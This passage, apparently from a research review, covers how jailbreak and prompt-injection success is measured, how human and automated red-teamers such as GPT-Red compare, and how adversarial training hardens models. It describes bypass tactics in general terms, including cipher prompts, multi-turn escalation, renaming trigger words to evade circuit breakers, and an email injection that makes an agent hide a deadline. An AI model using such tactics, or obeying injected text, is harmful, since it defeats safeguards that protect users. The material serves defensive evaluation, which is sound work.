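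The result doesn't show that judges are wrong half the time on ordinary responses, because the sample left out everything the first judge had rejected, including most of the plain refusals, which are easy to classify. But a search that stops at its first apparent success depends on the kind of verdict these judges got wrong. In one comparison, an attack called Best-of-N, which tries up to 10,000 random variations of a request, had the highest success rate of any attack before the researchers corrected for false positives and the lowest afterwards. Combining several judges didn't solve the problem, because they often made the same mistakes. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged responses for each request. Attackers can also manipulate model judges, and *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) reports that a judge's resistance to manipulation depends heavily on its instructions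 and underlying model.

Plausible but wrong answers are especially hard to judge. Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, collected 154 responses from models that had chosen to answer a harmful request with deliberate errors instead of refusing. A judge that tests for real usefulness should reject these responses, although the researchers didn't check each one for errors. A basic language-model judge accepted 57.8% of them, and StrongREJECT accepted 95.5%. Yet StrongREJECT agreed with human labels on 92% of a more ordinary set of 262 responses.

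Wu and colleagues' own judge, SEAV, splits a response into steps, checks each step against web sources, and works out which steps must come before others. It accepted 42.2% of the deliberately wrong answers with Gemini 3 Flash as its underlying model, but 18.2% when the researchers switched to GLM-5 and a different search tool. Changing only the search tool moved the rate by less than one percentage point, so the result depends heavily on the model.

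They also used 137 ordinary how-to guides to test whether judges detect steps in the wrong order. When the researchers put the steps in an impossible order, such as pouring the water for tea before boiling it, StrongREJECT changed only 1.5% of its favourable verdicts, while SEAV changed 61.0%. The plain judge changed 71.9%, but it also changed 26.6% when the new order was still workable, so some of its apparent success came from inconsistency.

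SEAV then re-examined responses that four existing datasets had labelled as successful jailbreaks. It rejected 22.1%, 34.7% and 51.0% from three datasets and none from the fourth. Each sample had only 49 to 77 responses, and nobody independently settled the disagreements between SEAV and the original labels, so these percentages aren't error rates for those labels. Wu and colleagues also accept that models should refuse some requests whatever the quality of the answer, so even a wrong answer to one of these is a failure of the safeguards.

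Researchers check all these judges against people, who are expensive and have limits too. Souly and colleagues spent their whole labelling budget of $2,500 on the 1,361 responses. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* judged only whether the model complied. They did not judge whether its instructions would work, which often takes an expert. Pairs of human reviewers agreed only 76.5% of the time even on the narrower question of whether SEAV had handled the order of steps correctly.

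### How much worse is a jailbroken answer?

A jailbreak that makes a model more willing to answer can also make its answers worse. One early study had claimed a 43% success rate on GPT-4 from translating requests into Scots Gaelic alone. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce this, they got mostly empty or incoherent answers. To measure ability separately from willingness, they applied 37 jailbreaks to harmless exam questions, which GPT-4o had no reason to refuse. The jailbreaks best at preventing refusals tended to lower its exam score the most.

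In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained models to refuse harmless questions in subjects such as maths and biology, where they could check the answers. Every jailbreak they tested got past the refusals on maths, but accuracy fell by up to 92%.

More capable models lose much less of their performance when jailbroken. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied 28 jailbreaks to five of Anthropic's Claude models and measured how their scores changed on multiple-choice science questions. Haiku 4.5, the least capable, lost 33.1% of its normal score on average, while Opus 4.6 at its highest thinking setting lost 7.7%. The gap is partly because 19 of the jailbreaks put the question into a cipher, which weaker models often failed to decode. Across all the models, the loss was 21.8% on the questions that needed the most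 reasoning and 12.0% on those that mostly needed recall.

These figures use the best of ten ways of asking for an answer, so a less careful attacker would probably lose more. Multiple-choice questions may also understate the loss on longer work, since a version of Opus 4.6 lost an average of 40% in a preliminary test on an agent's task. Even so, Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on poor answers as a safeguard.

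### What repeated tries do to a success rate

Attackers can usually try again, and an attack that works 1% of the time has about a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 independent tries. The formula, 1 − (1 − p)^K, applies to one request at a time, and putting an average across requests into it can give the wrong answer. Suppose 10% of tries succeed overall. If every request has a 10% chance, 50 tries will succeed on 99.5% of the requests. If one request in ten always works and the others never do, 50 tries will succeed on only 10%. Real results fall between these extremes. In Russinovich and colleagues' test on GPT-4, PAIR succeeded in 40.0% of tries. If all requests had been equally easy, ten tries would have succeeded on 99.4% of them, but they succeeded on 76%.

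Chouldechova and colleagues showed how much the number of tries matters by varying the temperature of two Llama 2 models. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words. The success rate for a single try stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the rate of at least one success in 49 tries rose with temperature. Higher temperatures made success on a single try less likely for many requests, but raised the chance for others from almost zero to slightly above it, which is often enough to produce a success in 49 tries.

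Simply repeating a request can produce an apparent success rate close to that of a jailbreak. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, at a very high temperature, they got at least one apparent success for 83% of them. An earlier study, using a different judge, had reported 88% on this model for the best of 17 jailbreak methods. The 83% probably overstates harm, because some of the requests were harmless, such as one asking how subscriptions to adult websites work, and the judge had 50 chances per request to mistake a failure for a success. But the same problems could inflate the rates for jailbreaks too, so a new attack should at least beat plain repetition under the same conditions.

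### Units and budgets

Success *per attempt* is the percentage of tries that work, while success *per behaviour* is the percentage of requests on which at least one try works. Crescendo's rates on GPT-4 were 56.2% per attempt and 98% per behaviour. Tests of agents often report success *per scenario*, where a scenario fixes the user's task, the agent's tools and the attacker's goal. OpenAI's 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra is a per-scenario success rate for prompt injection, with 15 attempts.

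Besides limiting the number of tries, researchers may limit an attacker's queries, computation or hours. Counting queries makes sense for attacks on a commercial model, since the company may notice a flood of suspicious messages and close the account. But it leaves out work done elsewhere. A GCG suffix can take 256,000 evaluations on an open model and then only one query to the real target. A limit on computation would include those evaluations but would capture little of a human tester's effort, which is mainly time. A limit on hours doesn't account for the tester's skill.

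There is no standard way to convert between these budgets, and reuse complicates the comparison further. If an expert spends seven hours on a universal jailbreak and uses it for a thousand requests, the work averages about 25 seconds per request. Evaluations are therefore more informative if they report the resources needed to build an attack separately from those needed to use it, and show how success rises with the budget.

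### HarmBench and its successors

Papers on automated attacks had used at least nine different test set-ups before Mazeika and colleagues created HarmBench to replace them with one. Of HarmBench's 510 behaviours, 200 are self-contained requests, 100 ask for copyrighted text, 100 come with background text and 110 come with an image. The background text makes a request more specific and its answer harder to find elsewhere. A researcher searched Google for the answers to a sample of 20 behaviours with background text and found none, compared with half for an older dataset called AdvBench.

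Developers may tune attacks and defences on 100 of HarmBench's behaviours but must keep the other 410 for the final test. HarmBench also supplies a second judge for use during a search, so that attacks can't be tuned to exploit the errors of the judge that gives the final score.

In the first comparison, of 18 attack methods and 33 models, no attack or defence was uniformly effective. Every attack had a low success rate on at least one model, and every model was vulnerable to at least one attack. Larger models were no more robust than smaller ones from the same family, but robustness varied a great deal between families, which suggests that training mattered more than size.

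Those attacks and models are now out of date, but researchers still use the requests. Zymet and colleagues and Hu and colleagues used them in 2026, and *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) lists HarmBench among five benchmarks used in red-teaming. Hu and colleagues report a 99.5% success rate on GPT-4o, so some tests now leave little room for improvement. The requests are also public, which means developers can train on them, and none of the requests cover long conversations or agents.

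No single benchmark has replaced HarmBench. *A Coin Flip for Safety* introduces ReliableBench, which keeps only the 41 requests on which judges agreed best with people. This raises the judges' average accuracy to 70% but may leave out important harms that are hard to judge. Other projects combine many datasets. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, which Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe in *Securing the AI Agent*, offers more than 26 ways to alter requests from 16 datasets, along with separate tests for agents and the software around them.

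### When is a comparison fair?

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many published comparisons of success rates don't support the conclusions drawn from them. In some, the two rates measure different things. One study reported a success rate of 89% for its own attack on Llama 2 13B and 31% for GCG, but its attack got 392 responses to each request and used the most promising one, while GCG got only one. An attack with a 1% chance of working has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 independent tries. The new attack may still have been better, but these figures can't show that. A fairer test could have given GCG 392 tries too, using 392 of the 500 suffixes it produced as it ran.

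Two rates can also measure the same thing with different errors. If α is the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge accepts, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly accepts, then for single tries the expected result is:

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Suppose attacks really succeed half the time on each of two models, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. On one model it accepts 76% of successes and 16% of failures, which gives a measured rate of 46%. On the other it accepts 90% and 30%, which gives 60%. The second model looks less safe only because the judge makes different mistakes on it. A researcher who knows the error rates can correct for them:

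α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

The choice of judge can change which model appears more vulnerable. Andriushchenko and colleagues scored one attack with two judges. Its success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% with a language-model judge.

None of this matters to a tester who only wants to find a weakness, since one working jailbreak proves that it exists. But a fair comparison of rates has to meet several conditions:

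1. Both tests use the same definition of success, and say whether an attempt is enough or the answer has to be useful or correct.
2. They use the same requests, all of them harmful and all refused when asked plainly. There also have to be enough of them. By Souly and colleagues' calculation, 313 requests give a margin of error of up to 5 percentage points at 90% confidence. The same formula gives 12 points for 50 requests, the number in several of the studies above.
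3. The target has the same system prompt, temperature, response length and filters in both tests, unless one of these is what the researchers are comparing.
4. The attacks have the same budget and the researchers count success in the same unit. They include failed attempts and preparation in the cost, and report how well plain repetition does with the same number of tries.
5. People check a sample of the judge's verdicts for each target and each attack, and the researchers correct the rates if the errors differ. The judge that guided the search doesn't also give the final score.

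## Do people still find attacks that programs miss?

In 2024, expert testers got harmful answers from hardened models that automated attacks rarely broke. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of test scenarios and human testers in 13%. The 2024 result concerns jailbreaks, while OpenAI's concerns prompt injection, and the humans and programs had different numbers of turns and tries. No comparison so far meets all the conditions for a fair one.

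### Experts against older programs

Li, Han and colleagues (2024) compared experienced human testers with six automated attacks in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*. Most of the researchers worked at Scale AI, which does red-teaming for model developers. Most of the testers had worked on at least three leading language models before those models were released.

The targets were four hardened versions of Llama 3 8B. One used circuit breakers, which disrupt the model's internal activity when it starts to produce something harmful and often turn the answer into gibberish. Another used latent adversarial training (LAT), which trains a model to resist changes to the numbers in its inner layers. A third, DeRTa, was trained to refuse even partway through a harmful answer. The fourth, Cygnet, was a closed model from Gray Swan that also used circuit breakers.

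For each of 240 HarmBench requests, a tester had up to 30 minutes in an ordinary chat window. If the attack only partly worked, a second tester started again from scratch, and if a reviewer rejected a claimed success, another tester tried. The programs ran with their default settings, and two of them, GCG and AutoPrompt, used the models' weights. These are the success rates, in per cent:

| Attacker | Circuit breakers | LAT | DeRTa | Cygnet |
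|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human testers | 51.7 | 75.4 | 87.9 | 70.4 |
| Any of the six programs | 8.3 | 10.0 | 68.3 | 0.0 |
| PAIR | 5.4 | 5.8 | 29.6 | 0.0 |
| GCG | 2.9 | 2.9 | 35.0 | 0.0 |

The zeros for Cygnet come from the paper that introduced it, which may have used a different system prompt, so Li and colleagues warn against comparing them directly with the 70.4%. They ran both the human and automated attacks on the other three defences, where people beat all six programs combined by 20 to 65 percentage points. The judging was slightly stricter for people, because GPT-4o checked the human attacks after reviewers had approved them and rejected 6% to 12%.

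But the testers could hold a conversation, while each program had to succeed with a single message. About 92% of the testers' successful HarmBench attacks took more than one turn. Crescendo, an automated multi-turn attack, would have been a closer comparison, but its code wasn't public at the time.

The testers' comments show that they also adjusted to each defence. Certain words set off the circuit breakers, so testers renamed the things those words referred to. With the toy chatbot that guards the word "lantern", a tester could agree with it to call lamps "birds" and then ask which bird it had in mind. A game of saying the opposite of what one means worked well on DeRTa and Cygnet but hardly at all on LAT, so testers switched to other methods for LAT. Nobody adapted the programs to each defence in this way. The human attacks also involved some automation, since one tester had a language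 model write fake scholarly articles to show to Cygnet.

The same testers attacked a version of the model that had gone through unlearning, training meant to remove hazardous knowledge. They worked for a total of 240 hours to get it to answer 43 biosecurity questions, with no time limit per question. They succeeded on 11 more questions than the six programs combined. But their success rate was lower than on any of the HarmBench defences, perhaps because they had no technical training in biosecurity.

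Li and colleagues published the successful attacks as a dataset, Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks, with 2,912 prompts from 537 conversations. Each conversation comes with its main tactic, the time it took and the tester's notes. The researchers left out the models' replies and many conversations on sensitive subjects. Others can use it to test defences or train programs that attack over several turns.

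### People with scripts

Automation did better on Crucible, a public hacking platform. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Pearce and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts that 1,674 users made on 30 challenges over 400 days to March 2025. The challenges mixed prompt injection with jailbreaking. A typical task was to extract information that a model was protecting, and the platform's software confirmed each solution. Users could type into a chat window or send prompts by script, and there was no common limit on the number of tries.

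Users who automated at least some of their attempts at a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked only by hand. These rates count all of a user's attempts at a challenge together, and only about 2% of individual attempts succeeded.

This compares people with scripts to people without them, since somebody had to write each script and decide what it should try. Automation was also rare, appearing in 347 of roughly 6,600 user-challenge pairs, and in 187 of those the user had also worked by hand. The purely automated efforts succeeded 76.9% of the time and the mixed ones 63.1%. People may have turned to a second approach mainly when the first had failed, so the gap doesn't show that human involvement made things worse.

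Users who write scripts are probably more skilled and persistent than average, and the study didn't separate these traits from the effect of automation. Its method of classifying sessions may also have widened the gap, because Mulla and colleagues first labelled any session with 10 or fewer requests as manual. A visitor who typed three prompts and left would count as a manual failure. Such visitors may have been common, since the median user made 18 attempts and 41% of users never solved anything. People working by hand had an advantage on some challenges that needed creative reasoning, where those who succeeded were often about five times faster.

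### A jailbroken model that matched the experts

Scale AI's testers also helped build a program that did much of their work. *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak* (Kritz, Robinson and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which a person jailbreaks a model so that it will help with red-teaming, and that model then attacks others, including copies of itself. In the first version of the study, Scale AI reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, as attackers, jailbroke GPT-4o on 93.0% and 91.0% of HarmBench requests, respectively. A revised version a few months later reported 97.5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the attacker, a rate that Kritz and colleagues say matched expert human red-teamers.

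Within about a year, researchers at the same company went from reporting that people far outperformed programs to reporting a tie. But the targets differed, because GPT-4o had no special hardening of the kind Li and colleagues tested. Both attackers also succeeded on nearly every request, so the test can't show which is better. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best attacker model succeeded on 60.5% of requests, which leaves much more room for people to do better or worse. The method also still needs a person at the start, although the prompts that turned one model into an attacker worked on almost all the others.

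### A contest against a search program

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported success rates near zero for attackers. They picked the attack they thought most likely to beat each defence and adapted it to that defence. They also checked the successes by hand to make sure that the programs hadn't merely fooled the scoring. These are the results for the automated attacks:

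| Defence | Aimed at | How it works | Attack | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPO | Jailbreaks | Adds an optimised defensive prompt | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Circuit breakers | Jailbreaks | Disrupts harmful output | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| Spotlighting | Injection | Marks the trusted text | Search | Over 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Injection | Repeats the user's request | Search | Over 95% |
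| StruQ | Injection | Trains on known attacks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| Meta SecAlign | Injection | Trains on known attacks | Search | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Injection | Screen text with a separate model | Search | Over 90% each |
| PIGuard | Injection | Screens text with a separate model | Search | 71% |
| MELON | Injection | Runs the task twice and compares actions | Search | 76% |
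| Data Sentinel | Injection | Checks whether a model can still repeat a secret | Reinforcement learning | Bypassed in every case |

When the search program had information about how MELON worked, its success rate rose to 95%. Rates for different defences aren't comparable, because the tests and models differed. The model behind the defence also greatly affected the success rate. Against GPT-5 Mini, the same search succeeded 47% to 81% of the time, depending on the defence.

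Nasr and colleagues compared their search program with human contestants on 29 prompt-injection scenarios that both had attacked. At least one contestant succeeded in every scenario, while the program succeeded in 69% of them with up to 800 queries each. The researchers concluded that developers can't yet rely on automated methods alone to find every weakness.

That 100% is the combined result of many people, however. Up to several hundred people attacked each scenario, and only one of them had to succeed, whereas the program had a single run with no restarts. In the contest's figures for GPT-5 Mini, at most 1.4% of submissions worked on any one challenge, but a large crowd can succeed even at rates that low.

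Only three contestants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75% of them, about two scenarios more than the program, and the other two did worse than the program. People put more effort into some scenarios than others, which may have lowered their individual scores. The program usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, and its results varied widely between runs, so Nasr and colleagues think it would gain more from several independent runs than from one longer run.

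The contestants also didn't know which model they were attacking or whether a defence was in place, while the program could receive a detector's confidence score. To earn points, contestants had to carry out the attacker's task without breaking the user's own, but the published comparison counts only success at the attacker's task.

### GPT-Red against contestants

The people in OpenAI's comparison came from another contest, which *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios, for $40,000 in prizes. In one scenario, an assistant checks a user's email for urgent messages. The attacker writes part of a marketing email that has to get the assistant to mark a message about a deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

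Contestants saw the conversation up to that point and knew which action they had to make the agent take. Software checked whether the agent had taken the action, and in most scenarios a judge model also checked that the agent's reply gave the user no sign of the attack. Between 0.5% and 8.5% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model.

Wallace and colleagues recreated this set-up inside OpenAI, with GPT-5.1 as the defender, and replaced the human attacks with new ones. When GPT-5.5 wrote a single attack without access to the defender, it did about as well as the human testers. It did much better when it could test drafts on the defender first. GPT-Red, which OpenAI had trained to use that feedback, did best. According to the company's announcement, it succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people.

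The 13% can't be the contest's success rate per attempt, because even the most vulnerable model's rate was below 9%. It probably isn't the share of scenarios in which anyone succeeded, either. Dziemian and colleagues later assembled 2,679 successful attacks, using at most nine for each pairing of a model with a scenario. Attacks must therefore have succeeded in at least 298 of the 533 pairings, or 56%. GPT-5.1 may have been harder to attack than the average model, but probably not by enough to bring its share down to 13%.

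The success rate per submission comes close to the 13% figure. It was 12.8% across all the models, and contestants could make any number of attempts before choosing which to submit for judging. If the 13% is a figure of this kind, it describes the average entry in an open contest. Dziemian and colleagues note that skill varied widely and that a few contestants had a disproportionate influence on the results. The best contestants might have come much closer to GPT-Red.

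Wallace and colleagues themselves deny that GPT-Red is generally better than people. They point out that people may come up with scenarios or kinds of attack that it has missed.

### Why do the results disagree?

| Study | Target and judge | People | Program | People's success | Program's success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Jailbreaks of three open defences, judged by people and GPT-4o | Many turns, 30 minutes per tester | Six programs, one turn each, default settings | 52–88% | 8–68% |
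| Mulla and colleagues | 30 mixed challenges, checked by software | By hand, no set limit | Users' own scripts, no set limit | 47.6% | 69.5% |
| Kritz and colleagues | Jailbreaks of GPT-4o on HarmBench | Expert testers | Jailbroken Claude 3.7 Sonnet | About the same | 97.5% |
| Nasr and colleagues | 29 injection scenarios, checked by software | A whole contest, any success counts | One search of up to 800 queries | 100% (best individual 75%) | 69% |
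| Wallace and colleagues | Injection scenarios on GPT-5.1, checked mostly by software | Contestants of mixed skill | GPT-Red, with repeated tests on the defender | 13% | 84% |

People had their largest lead when they could hold a conversation and the programs couldn't. In the two injection contests, an attacker wrote one piece of text and the agent acted on it, so human testers lost the advantage of being able to build up to a request gradually or recover from a refusal. These results don't show how people would compare with an automated attacker that also holds conversations, because Li and colleagues neither tested one nor limited their testers to one turn.

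Being able to test attacks on the defender explains part of GPT-Red's lead. GPT-5.5 roughly matched people until it could test its drafts, and then it clearly beat them. Contestants could also see the agent's response and try again, but they may have done so less on each target. The average contestant made about 585 attempts, spread over as many as 41 scenarios and 13 models, whereas GPT-Red could keep revising an attack on the same scenario instead of moving on to an easier one.

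Such persistence is most useful when every attempt can be judged reliably, as when software can check the agent's actions. With jailbreaks, a program that tries hundreds of prompts may end up with one that the judge wrongly counts as a success. A human tester would have to make the same mistake before reporting that prompt. GPT-Red's lead on injections that software can check is therefore weak evidence about jailbreaks, on which it also had less training.

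The age of the programs may matter more than any of this. All six in Li and colleagues' study dated from 2023 or earlier. Results against circuit breakers allow a rough comparison with a newer program. In Li and colleagues' study, the six programs together succeeded on 8.3% of requests and people succeeded on 51.7%. A year later, Nasr and colleagues attacked the same kind of defence with a program that used reinforcement learning, and it succeeded on every request.

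The newer program also had better conditions. Its attacker model had no safety training and could read the research paper's description of the defence. For each request, it had 32 sessions of five attempts and a score based partly on the target's token probabilities, which a person in a chat window can't see. The judges and requests differed too. Still, a program adapted to the defence got past it, which had seemed to require human ingenuity.

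More recent work on jailbreaks mostly compares programs with each other. In *Red-TTT*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) keep training the attacker model during its attack on each request, instead of fixing its weights beforehand. With 120 samples per request, the average success rate was 72.4%, compared with 55.9% for an attacker that took the same number of samples without learning. There seems to be no published test from late 2026 that gives people and programs the same jailbreak tasks on current models, so it is unclear whether experts still have an advantage there.

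### Do people invent more?

A program could succeed more often than people and still miss a kind of attack that a person would think of. In 2024, OpenAI said that automated attackers tended either to repeat known strategies or to produce new ones that didn't work. Nasr and colleagues' search program tried encodings, other languages, poems, fake system logs and much else, but the researchers noticed no strategy that wasn't already in the literature or online.

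OpenAI has since reported more originality from automated attackers. In a post about protecting its Atlas browser, it says that an attacker trained with reinforcement learning can discover new, realistic prompt injections from start to finish. The best-documented example of an original attack is GPT-Red's fake chain of thought, but outside researchers found it at about the same time, so people hadn't missed it.

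None of the five comparisons measured how original the human attacks were. Li and colleagues' testers had to file each successful jailbreak under one of seven tactics that Scale AI had developed in earlier projects, so the labels would not reveal a new idea. The testers' notes do describe some improvisation, including the fake articles and a change in the requested tone that worked on LAT after a favourite approach had failed. These are new variations, but it is hard to say whether any is a new kind of attack.

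Crowds also repeat themselves. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked across 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several families of models. Contestants could reuse an attack that had worked on one model against the next, so the 8,648 successes represent far fewer distinct ideas. A fair test of originality would group human and automated attacks by how they work, then count the groups that only people or only programs found.

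### Who covers more ground?

Programs can test far more requests than people can. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports an automated jailbreak campaign that used 7,826 different harmful requests. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, confirmed it. Without a human expert guiding the attacks, the program obtained 1,315 confirmed harmful answers from Opus 4.8, 620 from Fable 5 and 1,282 from Fable 5.1. The answers covered every category of harm tested. The totals are not a fair comparison of the models, because Fable 5.1 faced only two of the four kinds of attack.

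If human testers had spent 30 minutes on each of those requests, as in Li and colleagues' study, testing one model once would have taken 3,913 hours, or about two years of full-time work for one person. A company that wants to know on which topics a model's safeguards are weak will get a more complete answer from a program.

But that answer may not hold for human attackers. Automated attacks made Cygnet look stronger than the open circuit-breaker model, but people broke Cygnet more often (70.4% against 51.7%). Li and colleagues also found that some topics, such as harassment and bullying, were harder for programs than for people. A developer who used the automated results to decide where to strengthen defences could choose the wrong place.

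A program's coverage also depends on the scenarios it is given. People wrote the contest scenarios, decided which part of each conversation the attacker could change and defined what would count as harm. GPT-Red found more ways to succeed within those limits, but it wasn't looking for risks outside the scenarios. Finding such risks is one of the main reasons companies hire outside experts. OpenAI says it will continue to use human and third-party testers alongside GPT-Red.

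### What does each attack cost?

Li and colleagues say that human red-teaming costs orders of magnitude more than the automated attacks they tested, and that a comparison with equal budgets might give a different result. Their testers' successful attacks took 12.6 to 17.3 minutes on average, depending on the defence. Given the number of successes, that comes to about 172 hours across the four defences, not counting failed attempts or the reviewers' time. PAIR's jailbreaks of Vicuna had cost only a few cents each, but Vicuna was a much easier target, and PAIR mostly failed on the hardened models.

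Contests can be cheap. Dziemian and colleagues' prize fund came to less than $5 per successful injection, though this excludes the cost of building the scenarios, running the models and judging the entries, as well as the unpaid time of everyone who didn't win. The number of successes grew roughly in line with the number of attempts until the contest closed, so the contestants hadn't run out of attacks.

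Few organisations other than OpenAI could afford to train an attacker like GPT-Red, but once it is trained, the company can run it against each new model without recruiting anyone. OpenAI says a main reason for building it was that human exercises take a long time to design and run, and don't produce enough varied attacks to train a model on.

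## What do defences gain from automated attacks?

A developer who finds a working attack can train the model to resist it, train a separate filter to catch it, or keep it as a test for the next version. An attack used to train the model is a poor test, because the model will probably pass it. Developers therefore need a large supply of attacks, which automated attackers can provide. For the leading models, the best-documented gain from training is against prompt injection, while much of the defence against jailbreaks comes from filters.

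### Rounds of attack and repair

R2D2 and continuous adversarial training update their attacks at every training step. A simpler method is to collect a batch of attacks, retrain the model on them, and then attack the new version. *MART* (2023) describes this cycle with two language models. In each round, an attacker model writes prompts for the current target, and reward models score the replies. The attacker trains on the prompts that drew unsafe replies. The target trains on its own replies that scored well, a technique called rejection sampling. In the next round, the attacker writes prompts for a target that has learned to resist its old ones.

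After four rounds, violations had fallen by 84.7% as scored by a reward model and by 53.7% as judged by human evaluators, while the target remained about as helpful as before. A likely reason for the gap is that reward models had also picked the training examples, so the target learned to write answers that score well, which aren't always safe. The target also had more room to improve because it began with little safety training.

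Diao, Li and colleagues (2024) use a similar cycle in *SEAS*. The attacker learns which prompts worked, and the target learns from the same exchanges which replies were safe. After three rounds, the researchers judged the target about as safe as GPT-4, and the attacker had become better at breaking other advanced models too.

*MART* left multi-turn attacks for future work, and *MTSA* (2025) extends the cycle to them. It uses more than 2,000 attack goals chosen from five public datasets, including HarmBench. HarmBench can't serve as an independent test of a model that has trained on its requests.

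Training on attacks alone can make a model suspicious of anything that resembles one. The WildTeaming researchers tried to prevent this when they turned their mined tactics into a training set of about 262,000 prompts with answers, called WildJailbreak. It has four kinds of prompt:

- plain harmful requests, which the model should refuse
- harmful requests disguised with the mined tactics, which it should also refuse
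- harmless requests that look harmful, which it should answer
- harmless requests written with the same tactics as the disguised ones, which it should also answer

For the chatbot that guards the word "lantern", the last kind might be a quiz-show scene in which the host asks for the capital of Peru. Without such examples, the chatbot could learn to refuse harmless quiz-show prompts. The researchers trained models with and without each part of the data and found that the best balance between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones required all four parts.

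### Training attacker and defender together

Alternating rounds of attack and training create a delay, because the attacker works on a fixed target and the target then trains on attacks that may soon be out of date. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, remove this delay with self-play. One model both writes the attacks and answers them, and a reward model determines which role won.

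They treat this as a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. If A is the attacker's strategy, D the defender's, and r(x, y) the safety score of reply y to prompt x, the game is:

max_D min_A E[r(x, y)], where x comes from A and y from D

They prove that if the game reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy, the defender replies safely to every possible prompt. In a simple version of the argument, the defender scores 1 for a safe reply and 0 for an unsafe one. It could always score 1 by refusing everything, so at equilibrium it must score 1 against the attacker's current prompts. If it were unsafe on any other prompt, the attacker could gain by switching to that one, and the game wouldn't be at equilibrium. In the "lantern" example, the game isn't at equilibrium if the defender resists poems but not museum labels, because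 the attacker can switch to museum labels.

The proof assumes that the game converges, which real training isn't guaranteed to do. For example, an attacker that has settled on poems may never try a museum label, even though it would work. "Safe" also means safe according to the reward model. The theorem doesn't rule out over-refusal either, since a defender that refuses every request would satisfy it.

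The experiments are therefore more informative than the theorem. Liu and colleagues trained five models from the Llama and Qwen families and tested them on 14 benchmarks. The largest improvement in safety was 95%. The attacks were also 17.8% more varied in meaning, which fits OpenAI's finding about attackers that train against an improving defender.

If one model is trained as both attacker and defender, releasing the defender also means releasing a model that has practised writing attacks. OpenAI avoids this by keeping GPT-Red separate from its products.

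### How OpenAI hardened GPT-5.6

OpenAI has published a detailed account of using an automated attacker, GPT-Red, to train a leading model. Wallace and colleagues used earlier versions of GPT-Red in training from GPT-5.2 onwards (OpenAI's announcement gives GPT-5.3) and the finished version for GPT-5.6. They report results for the hardened model only on prompt injection.

OpenAI started with tasks like those it already used for training, such as searching the web, reading email or editing code. GPT-Red planted the attacks, sometimes as pictures, and the defender still had to finish the user's task. Without that requirement, the defender could have learned to stop work at the first sign of an attack, which would have made it safe from injections but useless.

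A smaller experiment gives the clearest evidence that a trained attacker produces better training data. Wallace and colleagues trained a small GPT-5 model against each of three kinds of attacker: a prompted model, a prompted model that could test its drafts on the defender, and a model that learned to attack through self-play. They then measured resistance to direct injections on tests not used in training. The defender trained against the self-play attacker improved fastest and ended up the most resistant.

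For GPT-5.6, the researchers made the test harder than the training. They tried each of a set of GPT-Red's attacks several times and ranked the attacks by how often they worked. They then trained on the weaker half and tested on the stronger half. They also held out from training one dataset from each broad area, such as web search, and all of agentic coding.

These are the main results:

| Test | Type of injection | Result for GPT-5.6 |
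|---|---|---|
| Stronger half of GPT-Red's attacks, unseen datasets and agentic coding | Indirect | Resisted between 50% and 89%, depending on the test |
| New attacks by GPT-Red in the contest scenarios | Indirect | Under 4% of attempts succeeded |
| Human attacks from the 2025 contest, replayed | Indirect | Resisted all of them |
| Fake chain-of-thought attacks | Direct | Resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |

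The first row shows that training on weak attacks helped against stronger ones, and on a type of task where the model hadn't been trained against attacks. Nearly half of the attacks still worked in the worst case. Some of the apparent failures may be scoring errors, which the researchers say can stop any model from reaching 100%.

The most striking rise, from 5.2% to 95.9%, doesn't show how much GPT-Red's attacks added, because the two models were released months apart and differed in much more than this training. There is no published result for a GPT-5.6 trained without GPT-Red's attacks. The test also used attacks from a training run that had specialised in this one trick. Of the six tests of direct injection, five used attacks from OpenAI's own automated attackers. The sixth used attacks from Tensor Trust, an online game in which people try to talk a model into granting access, and GPT-5.6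 improved on that test too.

The drop from the 84% that GPT-Red achieved against GPT-5.1 to under 4% in the contest scenarios is partly due to a change of unit. OpenAI describes the 84% as a share of scenarios, while the 4% is an average over attempts. The improvement is still large, because attack success fell steadily from GPT-5.3 onwards when the researchers used the same measure for each model. They tested the models without the extra safeguards in OpenAI's products, so a real attacker would probably do worse.

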